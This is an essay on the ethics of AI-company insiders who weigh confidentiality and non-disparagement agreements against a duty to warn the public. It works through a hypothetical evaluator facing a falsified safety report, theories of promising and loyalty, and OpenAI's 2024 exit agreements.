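# AI lab insiders: duties of confidentiality and duties to warn the public

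## The insider's choice and the duties that bear on it

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have much information that the public lacks, such as what a model can do and where its safeguards failed in testing. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who knows some of it. Insiders commonly sign a confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal the employer's non-public information. Some later come to believe that the company is misleading or endangering the public. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), a group of current and former staff, wrote in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. The ethical question of what an insider owes in that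 position draws on older work about promises, professional duty, and whistleblowing in government and business.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a frontier AI company tests models before their release. When she joined, she signed a confidentiality agreement that covers all non-public information about the company's models, tests and plans, and that still binds her if she leaves. The company has released a model together with a safety report. According to the report, no tester got the model to give usable help with making a biological weapon. The evaluator knows this is false because she ran some of the tests herself, and the model gave such help in several of them. Her managers had the results weeks before the report came out. She did not write the report, which customers and government officials rely on.

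### What the evaluator could do

She has at least seven options. The table puts them in rough order of how much each reveals.

| Option | What people outside the company learn | Does it breach the confidentiality agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing | No |
| Object internally | Nothing | No |
| Resign quietly | That she has left | No |
| Resign with a public statement of opinion | That an insider thinks badly of the company's conduct | No, if the statement gives away no non-public fact |
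| Sign a public letter | That a group of insiders shares a worry or a demand | No, on the same condition |
| Report to a regulator | Officials learn that the claim is false, and how she knows | Yes on its wording, unless an exception in the agreement or a law permits the report |
| Give documents to the press | Everyone can learn it, with the evidence | Yes |

An insider can object through an internal channel, such as a manager, a hotline or the company's board. This doesn't break her promise of secrecy, because the information stays with the company she made the promise to. However, the company may also have rules about which teams can see which results.

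Statements of opinion are harder to classify. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his two former employers were "gambling with our lives", according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). That is a judgement and contains no test result. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, is likewise a request for government policy. But the evaluator is less free to speak than these examples suggest. She gives only an opinion if she writes that she no longer trusts the company, but if she writes that nobody should trust the latest report's claims about biological weapons, she reveals nearly everything to readers who know that she ran those tests. A non-disparagement clause can also restrict her. It forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts, so an insider who has signed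 one may break a contract by publishing an opinion that reveals no secret.

Reporting to a regulator does pass non-public information to an outsider. Delmas explained in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015) that US federal and state laws protect many whistleblowers from retaliation by their employers, but that these laws are limited in whom they cover and how much they protect. Hilton and colleagues added that the usual protections concern illegal activity, and many of the risks that worry AI staff are not yet regulated. The evaluator would therefore have to find out whether the false sentence in the report broke any law.

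Giving documents to the press is the clearest breach of confidentiality. Workers in Britain who do it often struggle to get legal protection, particularly if their employer had already taken their concerns seriously, according to *Blowing the whistle to the media*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters. The breach is also the evaluator's alone, because a reporter who prints her test logs has made no promise to the company. Delmas pointed out that Edward Snowden, who leaked files of the US National Security Agency, had a supposed duty of secrecy that Glenn Greenwald, the journalist who published them, did not have.

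### Which of these acts are whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is an insider's deliberate disclosure of non-public information about suspected wrongdoing to someone who could remedy it. Philosophers and management scholars differ on which disclosures count, and the differences matter for the evaluator because people use the word both to praise and to blame.

Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrow definition with six necessary elements, which Delmas sets out as follows:

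- an act of disclosure, which the person intends;
- an actor who has, or used to have, privileged access to an organisation's information;
- a subject, namely some wrongdoing that people deliberately keep from others;
- a target, the organisation;
- a recipient outside the organisation who has the potential to remedy the wrong;
- an outcome, the information's entry into the public domain.

On this definition, an objection to the board is not whistleblowing, because the board is not an outside recipient. A resignation statement like Coxon's is not whistleblowing either if it discloses nothing that the company was hiding. Reporting to a regulator is a borderline case, because officials could remedy the wrong, but the information never becomes public if they handle the matter privately. Only a leak to the press clearly has all six elements, provided a newspaper prints it.

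Jubb's definition of whistleblowing does not depend on motive, so someone who discloses for money or out of a grudge may still be a whistleblower. This fits American practice, where, as Delmas mentions, the wealth manager Bradley Birkenfeld received $104 million for his disclosures about a bank. Jubb did require a free choice to make a public accusation, and he held that the act necessarily involves disloyalty to the organisation. The disloyalty condition is contentious because it settles by definition something an insider might reasonably dispute. The evaluator could think that she serves her company by getting the report corrected.

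*Whistleblowing: a broad definition and some issues for Australia* widens Jubb's definition so that the disclosure "may be internal or external" and need not reach the public record. Its reason is that the vast majority of whistleblowers at first believed that telling someone inside would put the matter right. Under this definition, the evaluator may become a whistleblower as soon as she takes her results to a director who has not seen them.

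The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980) that whistleblowers sound an alarm from within the organisation where they work, to draw attention to neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. Delmas reports that Bok, in a later book, described whistleblowing as a form of dissent that includes an accusation. Delmas agrees about the dissent but doubts that accusation sets whistleblowing apart, since an ordinary police informer may accuse people too. The evaluator, however, would find it hard to avoid making an accusation. "This model can help someone make a weapon" is only a warning by itself, but once the company has published the opposite, anyone who gives the warning also implies that the company was wrong or lied, and people would naturally suspect her managers.

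These definitions don't settle whether she ought to do it. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observed that many writers treat whistleblowing as an act that needs justification, and asked whether the harsh treatment whistleblowers often face puts it beyond the call of duty. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, sorted the main theories into two families. "Extrema Ratio" theories treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience, while "Deontic" theories treat it as an ordinary duty of the organisation's members, who answer to one another and so allow the organisation to correct itself. Choosing between them requires a view about where duties come from.

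### Duties that do not depend on results

A consequentialist judges an act by its results. On this view, the evaluator's promise matters only through its effects, such as the damage that breaking it would do to trust between the company and its staff. She should break it whenever doing so would have better results overall.

On non-consequentialist views, the rightness of an act depends on factors "other than or in addition to" the value of its consequences, according to SMU's *Kinds of Ethical Theories*, a university teaching text. Many of these views include constraints, which are moral bars on doing certain kinds of acts, such as lying, even when doing them would have better results. In the standard illustration, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it, although four more people would live.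 On the most familiar versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), one may not commit such a wrong even to prevent other people from committing more of the same wrongs. The evaluator, for instance, could not justify telling one lie by pointing to two company lies that it would stop.

Philosophers disagree about how firm constraints are. Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Threshold deontologists think that a constraint holds unless respecting it would be disastrous enough.

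If morality consisted only of constraints, the evaluator could satisfy it by resigning quietly. The constraints that seem to apply to her forbid breaking promises and lying, and she would respect both because she would reveal nothing and say nothing false. Critics of such views object to this as "keeping our own moral house in order", in the words of the same encyclopedia entry, while the world becomes much worse. She faces a real conflict only if she also has duties to do something for other people, or if her silence itself counts as taking part in the deception.

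### Ross's list

W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gave the classic account of how duties of these different sorts can conflict. His first example was someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by missing the appointment. Ross thought the person plainly should break the promise. He explained that the person has two duties, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances the second is "more of a duty". A consequentialist would instead explain the choice by the greater good that results.

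Ross called each of them a prima facie duty, meaning a feature that would make an act one's duty if the act had no other morally important features. He apologised for the phrase because it suggests a mere appearance, and he meant something real. The now common term "pro tanto duty" avoids that suggestion. A pro tanto duty has real weight, even when another duty outweighs it. Someone who rightly breaks a promise, Ross wrote, still feels compunction and still ought to make it up somehow to the person they promised. On this account, even if the evaluator were right to speak out, she would still owe the company something, perhaps at least to reveal no more than the danger requires.

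Ross offered a list of these duties and did not claim that it was complete:

- fidelity: keeping one's promises, including implicit ones;
- reparation: making up for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude: returning services that others have done for one;
- justice: preventing or correcting a distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve;
- beneficence: making other people's condition better;
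- self-improvement: making oneself better in virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence: not harming others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five of Ross's duties as basic, because he later placed justice and self-improvement under the general duty to produce good.

Ross used an example to argue that fidelity is a duty of its own, and not just one more way of doing good. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing. If only results mattered, one ought to break the promise, and Ross thought that on reflection we do not believe this. A utilitarian (a consequentialist who measures results by happiness or welfare) can reply that the example leaves out the effect on general trust. If keeping the promise strengthens trust by *x* and breaking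 it weakens trust by *y*, the totals are 1,000 + *x* for keeping it and 1,001 − *y* for breaking it, so keeping it is better as long as *x* + *y* is more than 1. Ross responded by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is any positive amount, however small. After the loss of trust, breaking the promise now yields 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than keeping it, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it.

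The argument persuades only readers who share Ross's reaction to the last step, and he admitted that he could not prove the point to anyone else. Both sides can agree that the evaluator should speak if silence would lead to many deaths, but the argument shows that they disagree when the benefit of speaking is smaller. A consequentialist needs only a slightly better result to justify speaking, while Ross wanted a much better one.

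### A conflict within one outlook

On Ross's list of duties, the evaluator's case for exposing secrets can rest on principle, as her case for keeping them does, and not only on concern for results. Ross put the duty not to lie under fidelity, alongside the duty to keep promises, because he thought people implicitly undertake not to tell lies when they enter a conversation or write "books that purport to be history and not fiction". A safety report purports to be a record of what happened in testing, so a company that publishes a false one breaks an undertaking to its readers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, Ross also thought that a lie does the hearer a positive injury, so lying breaches the duty not to harm as well. Anyone who condemns the evaluator for breaking her word to the company therefore has the same reason to condemn the company for deceiving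 the public, and the injury to the public is a further reason.

The company, not the evaluator, made the false statement, and her own explicit promise is to her employer. Unless her silence makes her a party to the deception, her duty to the public on Ross's list is mainly one of beneficence, which he ranked below not harming people and, normally, below keeping promises. At one point he wrote that benevolence takes priority "when and only when" the good at stake is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial". The evaluator's promise is not trivial, so read strictly, that condition would require her to keep it whatever the danger. Ross cannot have meant quite that, since he also accepted that it is right to break some promises because keeping them would be so disastrous to others. Beyond these rough rankings he thought no general rules were possible, and he quoted Aristotle's remark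 that "the decision rests with perception".

Four duties bear on the evaluator's choice. Her duty to keep her promise is a duty of fidelity. Loyalty to her employer, her colleagues or the company's mission overlaps with gratitude, but people also expect loyalty from those who have made them no promise and owe them no favour. A duty of non-complicity would forbid her to contribute to someone else's wrong, in this case the company's deception, but it is unclear whether staying silent contributes to it. Finally, she may have a duty to warn people of a serious danger that they face and do not know about. This is an urgent form of beneficence, and if her own work lent the report credibility, a duty of reparation may strengthen it.

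Of the options in the table, the promise rules out only the leak and perhaps the report to a regulator. Loyalty gives her a reason to object internally before she does anything public. Resigning quietly might end her complicity, but it would not fulfill a duty to warn the people who rely on the safety report, because they would still believe it.

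## What a promise of confidentiality binds an insider to

The evaluator promised to keep the company's secrets before she ran any tests. She could not have known that the company would publish a false safety report, but her promise covers the results anyway. Whether she still has to keep it depends partly on what makes promises binding.

### Why promises bind

Most moral duties, such as the duty not to injure people, apply to everyone and need no agreement, but a promise creates a new duty to one party because someone chose to create it. David Hume found this so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). He explained promising as a human convention that people uphold because it helps them cooperate. John Rawls added that someone who makes a promise takes advantage of a fair practice, so ignoring its rules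 would be free-riding.

T. M. Scanlon thought that such theories misplace the wrong. They imply that an insider who breaks her word wrongs everyone who relies on the practice of promising, when she seems mainly to wrong the employer she gave it to. Scanlon took the other side of a division that he described in his encyclopedia article *Promising* (1998), and saw a broken promise as a direct wrong to the person whose expectations it disappoints. His Principle F, which David Owens quoted in full in *A simple theory of promising* (2006), gives six conditions under which one person, X, must do something for another, Y:

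- X voluntarily and intentionally leads Y to expect that X will do it, unless Y agrees otherwise;
- X knows that Y wants assurance of this;
- X aims to provide the assurance, and has good reason to think that he or she has done so;
- Y knows that X has these beliefs and intentions;
- X intends Y to know this, and knows that Y does;
- Y knows that X has this knowledge and intent.

If all six hold, X must do it "in the absence of special justification", unless Y consents to X's not doing it.

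A standard hiring contract usually meets these conditions. The company asks for a signature because it wants assurance that its secrets are safe, the recruit signs to give that assurance, and each side knows what the other is doing. The company then shows her things it would otherwise have hidden. On Scanlon's account, because she led the company to rely on her, she must keep its secrets unless she has "special justification" for disclosing them.

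A long-standing objection is that it is circular to base the evaluator's duty on the company's trust. The company trusts her to keep quiet because she has promised, and so has a duty to. But if she has no duty until the company trusts her, her duty can't be its reason for trusting her.

Owens had a different complaint, that promises cannot exist just to give people reliable information. Suppose that Ann will enjoy a party only if Ben stays away, and she asks him for an assurance. He tells her that his doctor says he will be in bed for the next 48 hours with the side effects of a vaccine. Ann may now be more confident than if Ben had promised to stay away, because a medical fact is harder to change than his mind. But if the doctor is wrong, Ben is free to go, perhaps after warning her, whereas a warning would not be enough if he had promised. Owens concluded that promises serve what he called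 an authority interest, an interest in having the right to decide what somebody else will do. A person who accepts the promise of a lift home may demand the lift "for any reason, good or bad", or may let the driver off.

The two accounts mostly agree about hiring contracts, but they can disagree when a company fully expects leaks and collects signatures mainly so that it can sue. On Scanlon's account, the company's recruits have given it little assurance, so their duty looks weak. On Owens's account, the company has acquired the right to decide what they disclose, whatever it expects them to do. The evaluator could not then excuse a leak on his account by showing that it did no damage, because the decision was no longer hers. She also could not excuse it by saying that she never meant to promise silence about a false report. Owens held that nobody can make a promise by accident, but that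 someone can intend to take on an obligation while knowing little about what it will involve.

However, Owens was describing an interest that human beings have. It is less obvious that a corporation wants authority over people for its own sake. It more plausibly wants secrecy for the sake of profit, security or reputation, and these reasons may limit how much secrecy the promise requires.

### What the secrecy is for

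Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that a promise normally communicates a reason for doing the thing promised. They call this reason the promise's point, and think it helps determine what the promise requires and how strongly it binds. In one example, Leo promises a model ship to Karen, who collects them. If she gives up collecting and wants the ship for firewood, he no longer has to give it to her, even though he didn't state that exception. In another, a violinist promises her neighbour not to play on Sundays, and her duty weakens as he goes deaf.

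AI companies have good reasons to ask for secrecy. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argued for stronger legal protection but accepted that companies have a legitimate interest in guarding trade secrets, and that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. If the evaluator's agreement is meant to protect trade secrets, it binds her most strongly on things like training methods, and less on revealing only that a published claim is false, which would not help a rival build anything. Her duty would also weaken as the information aged.

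The company could reply that the agreement covers "all non-public information" for a good reason. Employees disagree about which secrets matter, and a company that had to rely on each employee's judgement would have little protection. The company also benefits from avoiding embarrassment, so that might be part of the agreement's purpose. This is a good answer to someone who leaks whatever she considers harmless. It works less well for the false report, because a recruit who signs a standard form would not think the company was asking her to help mislead officials.

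### Promises of wrongful silence

An insider who thinks it is permissible to speak despite her promise may believe that the promise never bound her, or that it does bind her but something else matters more. The difference affects what she owes her employer after she speaks. Owens defined an invalid promise in *Duress, deception, and the validity of a promise* (2007) as one whose breach does not wrong the person who received it.

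The simplest argument that a promise is invalid is that it is a promise to do something wrong. Delmas, drawing on the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, denied that people must keep every promise they freely make. In her examples from the television series *The Sopranos*, the gangster Christopher Moltisanti has no duty to kill his boss's rivals just because he promised to, and no duty to keep quiet about a murder his boss committed, even if he promised not to tell anyone. Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that if such promises were binding, people could escape any moral obligation by promising not to fulfil it.

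The promise about the murder is the closer parallel to the evaluator's, but Christopher would be promising silence about a particular crime, while the evaluator promised silence about everything she would learn at work, nearly all of it innocent. Delmas argued only that the weight of a promise depends partly on its content, so promises do not automatically override other duties. She then assumed for the sake of argument that officials have a pro tanto duty to keep government secrets, and argued that other considerations can outweigh it.

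Sidgwick noticed that, because some duties are weaker than others, a promise not to do something can be binding even when doing it would otherwise have been a duty. For example, a safety researcher might ordinarily have a duty to share a useful finding with people at other laboratories, and a confidentiality agreement could properly end that duty. So the evaluator can't show that her promise is void merely by showing that she would have a duty to speak without it.

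Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, went further and doubted that a promise is ever void just because it is a promise to do wrong. He imagined someone who promises to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. If the driver loses his nerve and doesn't turn up, he may appropriately feel guilty about letting his accomplices down. If they release him beforehand, he should be relieved, because he has avoided a further wrong. Owens thought this made sense only if the promise bound him to some degree. He also found it hard to say which promises would count as wicked. In one of his milder cases, a philosopher promises the head of the department not to tell colleagues something they ought to know, that they have very little chance of getting a new post. It is not at all clear that this promise is void.

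Riedener and Schwind take a middle position, which fits the evaluator's case better than either extreme. In their example, Uma promises Theo that she will kill a rival applicant for a job he wants. She has no obligation to kill anyone, but the purpose of her promise was to help Theo find work, so she may still owe him some innocent help, such as proofreading his application. A promise whose purpose is itself immoral creates no obligation. If the evaluator's managers had asked her after the tests for a separate promise not to tell officials, so that the false report could stand, that promise would not bind her on this account. Her hiring agreement would survive, because protecting trade secrets is a legitimate purpose, even if managers later try to use the agreement to hide a deception.

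### People who never agreed

Customers and officials rely on the safety report, but none of them agreed that the evaluator should keep quiet. One could therefore argue that her promise cannot count against them. Hugo Grotius, whom Owens quotes, held that a promise gets its force from the power of the person making it, "nor does it reach any farther". On this view, she could give up her own freedom to speak, but not anybody else's right to hear the truth from her, if they had such a right.

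Nearly all secrecy puts someone at a disadvantage. Competitors would like to know a company's methods, and investors would like to see its unpublished results. If any loss to an outsider voided a promise of secrecy, such promises would be worth little. The argument for voiding the promise is stronger when the insider already had a duty to the outsider. On Riedener and Schwind's account, someone who promises her bicycle to one friend and then to another normally owes it to the first. Similarly, an evaluator who had already promised a government agency to report dangerous results could not ordinarily cancel that promise by later signing a confidentiality agreement. Without such a prior duty, harm to the public is better understood as a reason that may outweigh the insider's promise, depending on how bad the harm is.

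### Deception at the time of signing

The way an employer obtains a promise can also undermine it. Suppose a recruiter told the evaluator that the company publishes every dangerous test result, knowing it had no plan to do so, and she signed because of that. Scanlon's Principle M, which Lee reproduces in *Scanlon's Principle M*, forbids this kind of inducement. Under the principle, unless there is a special justification, one may not get someone to act by leading her to expect something in return that one does not intend to provide, when she will foreseeably suffer a significant loss.

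Even if the company wronged her, she may still be bound by the agreement. Sidgwick thought that if both sides understood her promise to depend on the truth of what the recruiter said, it does not bind her once the statement proves false. He thought the question harder if the lie persuaded her to promise unconditionally. In a 2007 article, Owens compares two explanations of why deception invalidates promises. On the "fault account", deception invalidates a promise if it was wrong for the employer to induce the promise that way. On the "injury account", it does so only if inducing the promise that way wronged the person who made it. The accounts might give different answers if the company told its recruits the truth but collected their promises to mislead the public, because the company would be at fault but the people it injured would be outsiders.

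Few insiders can show that anyone lied to them when they joined. More often, a company means what it says about safety and then changes course as competition grows. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, reports that Carroll Wainwright, who left OpenAI in June 2024, said publicly that his faith in its non-profit structure had "significantly waned". He could have lost that faith even if everyone had been sincere at the start. Principle M would not cover such a case, because it concerns only people who never intended to do what they led others to expect.

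### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest case of pressure in the AI industry came from agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Kokotajlo had worked there for two years on governance and safety, with a focus on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum. On 11 May he confirmed there that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, and that the equity he gave up by refusing was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI.

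On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. In a passage that Willison quotes, she wrote that they barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. AIWI adds that the terms barred anything that might damage the company's finances or reputation, and that the threat to equity appears to have been common in OpenAI's departure agreements since 2017.

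OpenAI reversed itself quickly. Piper later said that the company had contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of her article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which he apologised for the provision and said "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provision and approved it. In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI said that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not people had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and release former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation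 was mutual.

Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity. A LessWrong commenter wrote on 24 May that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to "give back" his units, but according to the company, it had never cancelled them. When he refused to sign, he could not have known whether he would keep them.

The people who did sign may not be bound by their promise if they were coerced. Saprai's *Promising Under Duress* summarises the dominant view that a coerced promise gives the person who forced it no right to have it kept, and gives the victim no new reason to keep it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin agrees that it gives no right, but argues that it can still change what victims ought to do if they proposed the promise themselves, as they might when bargaining with a mugger. Departing OpenAI staff didn't propose theirs, since the company wrote the terms.

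A threat can be coercive even if some people resist it, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign doesn't show that other departing employees signed freely. It matters more whether OpenAI was offering them something or threatening to take away something that was already theirs. Paying a departing employee extra for silence is an offer, but threatening to cancel equity she has already earned is much closer to withholding her wages. A defender of the agreements could say that OpenAI's documents allowed for cancellation, so the equity was never unconditionally hers. That defense depends on staff having understood the condition when they accepted the equity, and Altman's apology makes this hard to believe. If the chief executive really didn't know about the provision, it would be unfair to assume that ordinary employees did.

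The threat also continued after people signed, because they could still lose their equity if they later criticised the company. The philosopher Eric Chwang argued that coercing a promise is a much less reliable way to get someone to do something than coercing the act directly. OpenAI's terms coerced both the promise and the silence, so a former employee who thought the promise worthless would still have had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

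### Two different promises

Kokotajlo wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak" because he had signed something when he joined OpenAI, but that he had taken on no additional obligations when he left. According to AIWI, he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

This was a reasonable way to treat the two promises. Someone who keeps a confidentiality agreement can still call her former employer reckless, but OpenAI's non-disparagement terms would have stopped her. The terms covered even criticism that revealed no secrets, as Bullock and Arnold point out, so the need to protect trade secrets cannot justify them. They mainly protected the company's reputation. Outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff might have assumed the staff had none, and the ban on mentioning the agreement kept anyone from correcting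 that impression.

Non-disparagement agreements are sometimes acceptable. Two parties who settle a dispute may each agree to stop attacking the other, and if neither agreed under threat, each has a fair claim to the other's silence. This may be why OpenAI left mutual agreements in place. Even a mutual promise would be harder to defend if it stopped someone from mentioning a serious danger.

By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo also kept the right to criticise OpenAI without having to show that the pressure made the agreement void. He would have had to show this if he had signed and kept the equity while planning to criticise the company anyway. Owens argued that an insincere promise is still valid, because the person making it deceives precisely by taking on an obligation that he does not mean to fulfil.

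### Release

On Owens's account, whoever receives a promise can cancel it, and OpenAI's reversal did this for many former employees at once. But they needed to know about it. According to the online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had emailed some former employees to release them, but few had publicly confirmed it. By AIWI's count, five have said that OpenAI released them, while more than 500 may have signed. Some of the others may know they are free but prefer not to say so, and some may not know.

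A promise not to enforce an agreement is weaker than a release from it. Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce the existing ones. Anyone who had signed was also free to say so. The commitment not to enforce the terms removes the fear of a lawsuit, but former employees may still be bound by what they promised. A scrupulous former employee might reasonably ask Anthropic to say explicitly that she no longer owes it her silence.

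Release is of limited use to the evaluator because the company has to grant it, and the company benefits from her silence. She could ask permission to tell officials about the test results, but if the company refuses, her promise still stands, even though the company ought to have agreed. Owens makes the same point about a friend who has offered to be best man at a wedding and then tries to back out. The groom may be obliged to release him, but the promise binds until he does. Asking is still worthwhile, since the company might agree, and if it refuses, it can't claim that nobody gave it a chance.

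### Accepting secrecy with open eyes

One argument against employees of frontier AI companies who complain about secrecy is that they accepted the money and the risk, so they should accept the secrecy too. Many earn a great deal, and they knew before they joined that the technology might be dangerous. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observes that they preferred to work at something closer to an ordinary startup, whose commercial prospects could make their equity worth millions.

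The objection does weaken some excuses for breaking a hiring agreement. A researcher who could easily have worked elsewhere was not under duress when she signed. If she had read the public warnings about AI, she can't say that learning of the work's general danger changed her obligations. But the evaluator is objecting to false test results. She accepted that her company would build risky models and keep its methods secret, not that it would publish false results. Even if she had foreseen the false report and signed anyway, she could have given up only her own claims in exchange for her salary, not the claims of the officials who rely on the report.

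OpenAI's exit agreements cannot be defended on the grounds that employees knowingly accepted them. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had prevented hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it, and many of its current employees did not realise this. Those who had signed the terms were not allowed to mention them, so other employees could hardly have known what they were accepting.

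### What an insider still owes after breaking a binding promise

Breaking a promise that was never binding does not wrong the person it was made to. If the exit agreements were void because of the threat to equity, a former OpenAI employee who signed one could criticise the company without wronging it. She could also keep the equity, because she had earned it by working.

The evaluator's position is different, because nothing suggests that the company deceived or threatened her when she joined, and her agreement has a legitimate purpose. It most likely binds her, so on Ross's view she would still owe something for breaking it, even if she were justified. Owens reached a similar view by considering someone who promises a drug to a few people and then gives it to a larger group whose lives it would save. He would have nothing to feel guilty about if an accident had destroyed the drug, but by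 giving it away he wrongs the people he promised, even though he is justified. They should not blame him, but it makes sense for him to feel guilty and ask for their forgiveness.

It would be strange for the evaluator to seek forgiveness from the managers who let the false report go out, since they would be complaining that she had exposed their own deception. She owes more to the company as a whole, which trusted her with many secrets unrelated to the report. Riedener and Schwind's account helps explain what she owes it. A father who promised his children to give up smoking for the sake of his health, and then smokes at a party, must stop again because the point of his promise still applies. In the same way, one justified disclosure would not free the evaluator from the rest of her agreement, so she should leave out the company's training methods and anything else that officials do not need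 in order to check her claim. Unless the danger is too urgent, she should also first ask the company to correct the report itself, since a correction would make it unnecessary to break her promise.

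## Loyalty to an employer, to colleagues and to a mission

Suppose the evaluator had never signed a confidentiality agreement. She would probably still think it wrong to post the company's training methods online out of boredom, or to let a teammate take the blame for her mistake. This is partly because it is wrong to harm anyone for no good reason. But many people think employees also owe their employer a loyalty that they do not owe other companies, and they call some insiders who speak out disloyal.

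The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* defines loyalty, roughly, as a disposition to stick with an attachment that one values for its own sake, and to protect the interests of its object even at some personal sacrifice. A promise requires no such attachment. The evaluator could keep the company's secrets for years without caring about the company, and someone who had signed nothing could be devoted to it. Loyalty also differs from gratitude. In the entry's example, the man the Good Samaritan rescued owes him thanks but not loyalty. An employee might be grateful to a company for training her, return the favor with good work, and then leave for a competitor.

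### Duska's argument against loyalty to companies

The philosopher Ronald Duska argued that employees have no duty of loyalty to a company, not even a pro tanto one, because a company is not a proper object of loyalty. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, identified two premises behind this conclusion:

- loyalty is appropriate only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward;
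- the relationship between an employee and a company does not demand such sacrifice.

If Duska is right, the evaluator has a simpler problem. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 summary*, a guide to a business ethics textbook, he thought the real conflict was between what whistleblowers owe society when they know their company is harming it and what they owe themselves when they can expect reprisals. The evaluator's fear for her career would still be a reason to stay silent, but she could not call that reason a duty to the company.

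Corvino replied that Duska's argument fails however one reads the phrase about self-sacrifice. If it means sacrifice with no expectation of return, the first premise is false, because friends expect help in return and are loyal to each other anyway. If it covers any effort beyond what a bargain pays for, the second premise is false, because some jobs do demand such effort, for example when a team has to work through a weekend to fix a dangerous fault.

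This doesn't prove that employees owe companies loyalty. Anyone who says they do still has to explain why, which is hard when both sides treat the job as a trade and the company would lay people off to save money. An employee could pledge loyalty, but that would again be a promise, and a vague one.

Corvino nevertheless agreed with Duska that loyalty does not conflict with a duty to blow the whistle. The philosopher Robert Larmer also argued that whistleblowing is compatible with employee loyalty. Taking away a drunk friend's car keys, for example, can be an act of loyalty. Similarly, the evaluator could be doing her company a favour by getting its safety report corrected now, because it might lose customers and face lawsuits if the truth came out a year later.

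However, if nobody else would ever discover the falsehood, correcting it might cost the company a large contract and gain it nothing. The evaluator could still say that acting honestly is in the company's true interest. A similar claim is plausible about a friend, whose life arguably goes worse if he becomes a liar, but it is less clear that a corporation has interests of this kind.

An evaluator who takes her test results to a regulator may have a better defence in arguing that she was not disloyal. Ewin, in *Corporate Loyalty*, held that disloyalty is always a vice, although loyalty is not always a virtue. If so, it matters which acts count as disloyal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates disloyalty mostly with abandoning someone for selfish or hypocritical reasons. That description would fit an evaluator who sold her results to a rival, but not one who risked her career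 by taking them to a regulator, even if the company suffered more as a result.

### Loyalty to stated values

Another response to Duska is to change what employees are loyal to. In *Whistle Blowing and Rational Loyalty*, Vandekerckhove and Commers (2004) proposed "rational loyalty", in which employees are loyal to an organisation's explicit mission statement, goals, values and code of conduct, and not to the physical organisation. It also requires an organisation that wants loyalty from its staff to make whistleblowing an official practice. *Rational loyalty and whistleblowing* (2008), a study of South Africa, concluded that only this conception of loyalty would let whistleblowing correct wrongdoing without serious harm to both the whistleblower and the organisation.

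Suppose the evaluator's company has publicly committed to reporting dangerous test results honestly. On this account, she is loyal if she tries to get the report corrected, and the managers who let it go out are disloyal.

Writers disagree about whether a person can be loyal to a mission. Uys and Senekal (2008), in *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty*, hold that one can be loyal only to people or groups of people, and contrast loyalty with acting on principle. The American philosopher Josiah Royce defined loyalty as a person's thorough and practical devotion to a cause. The disagreement is partly about words, but it can affect how patient an insider should be. Loyalty to people can survive their failings, and the economist Albert Hirschman thought that loyalty gives members a reason to stay and complain while an institution can still recover. Someone devoted only to a principle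 may have no reason to stay with a company that has dropped it.

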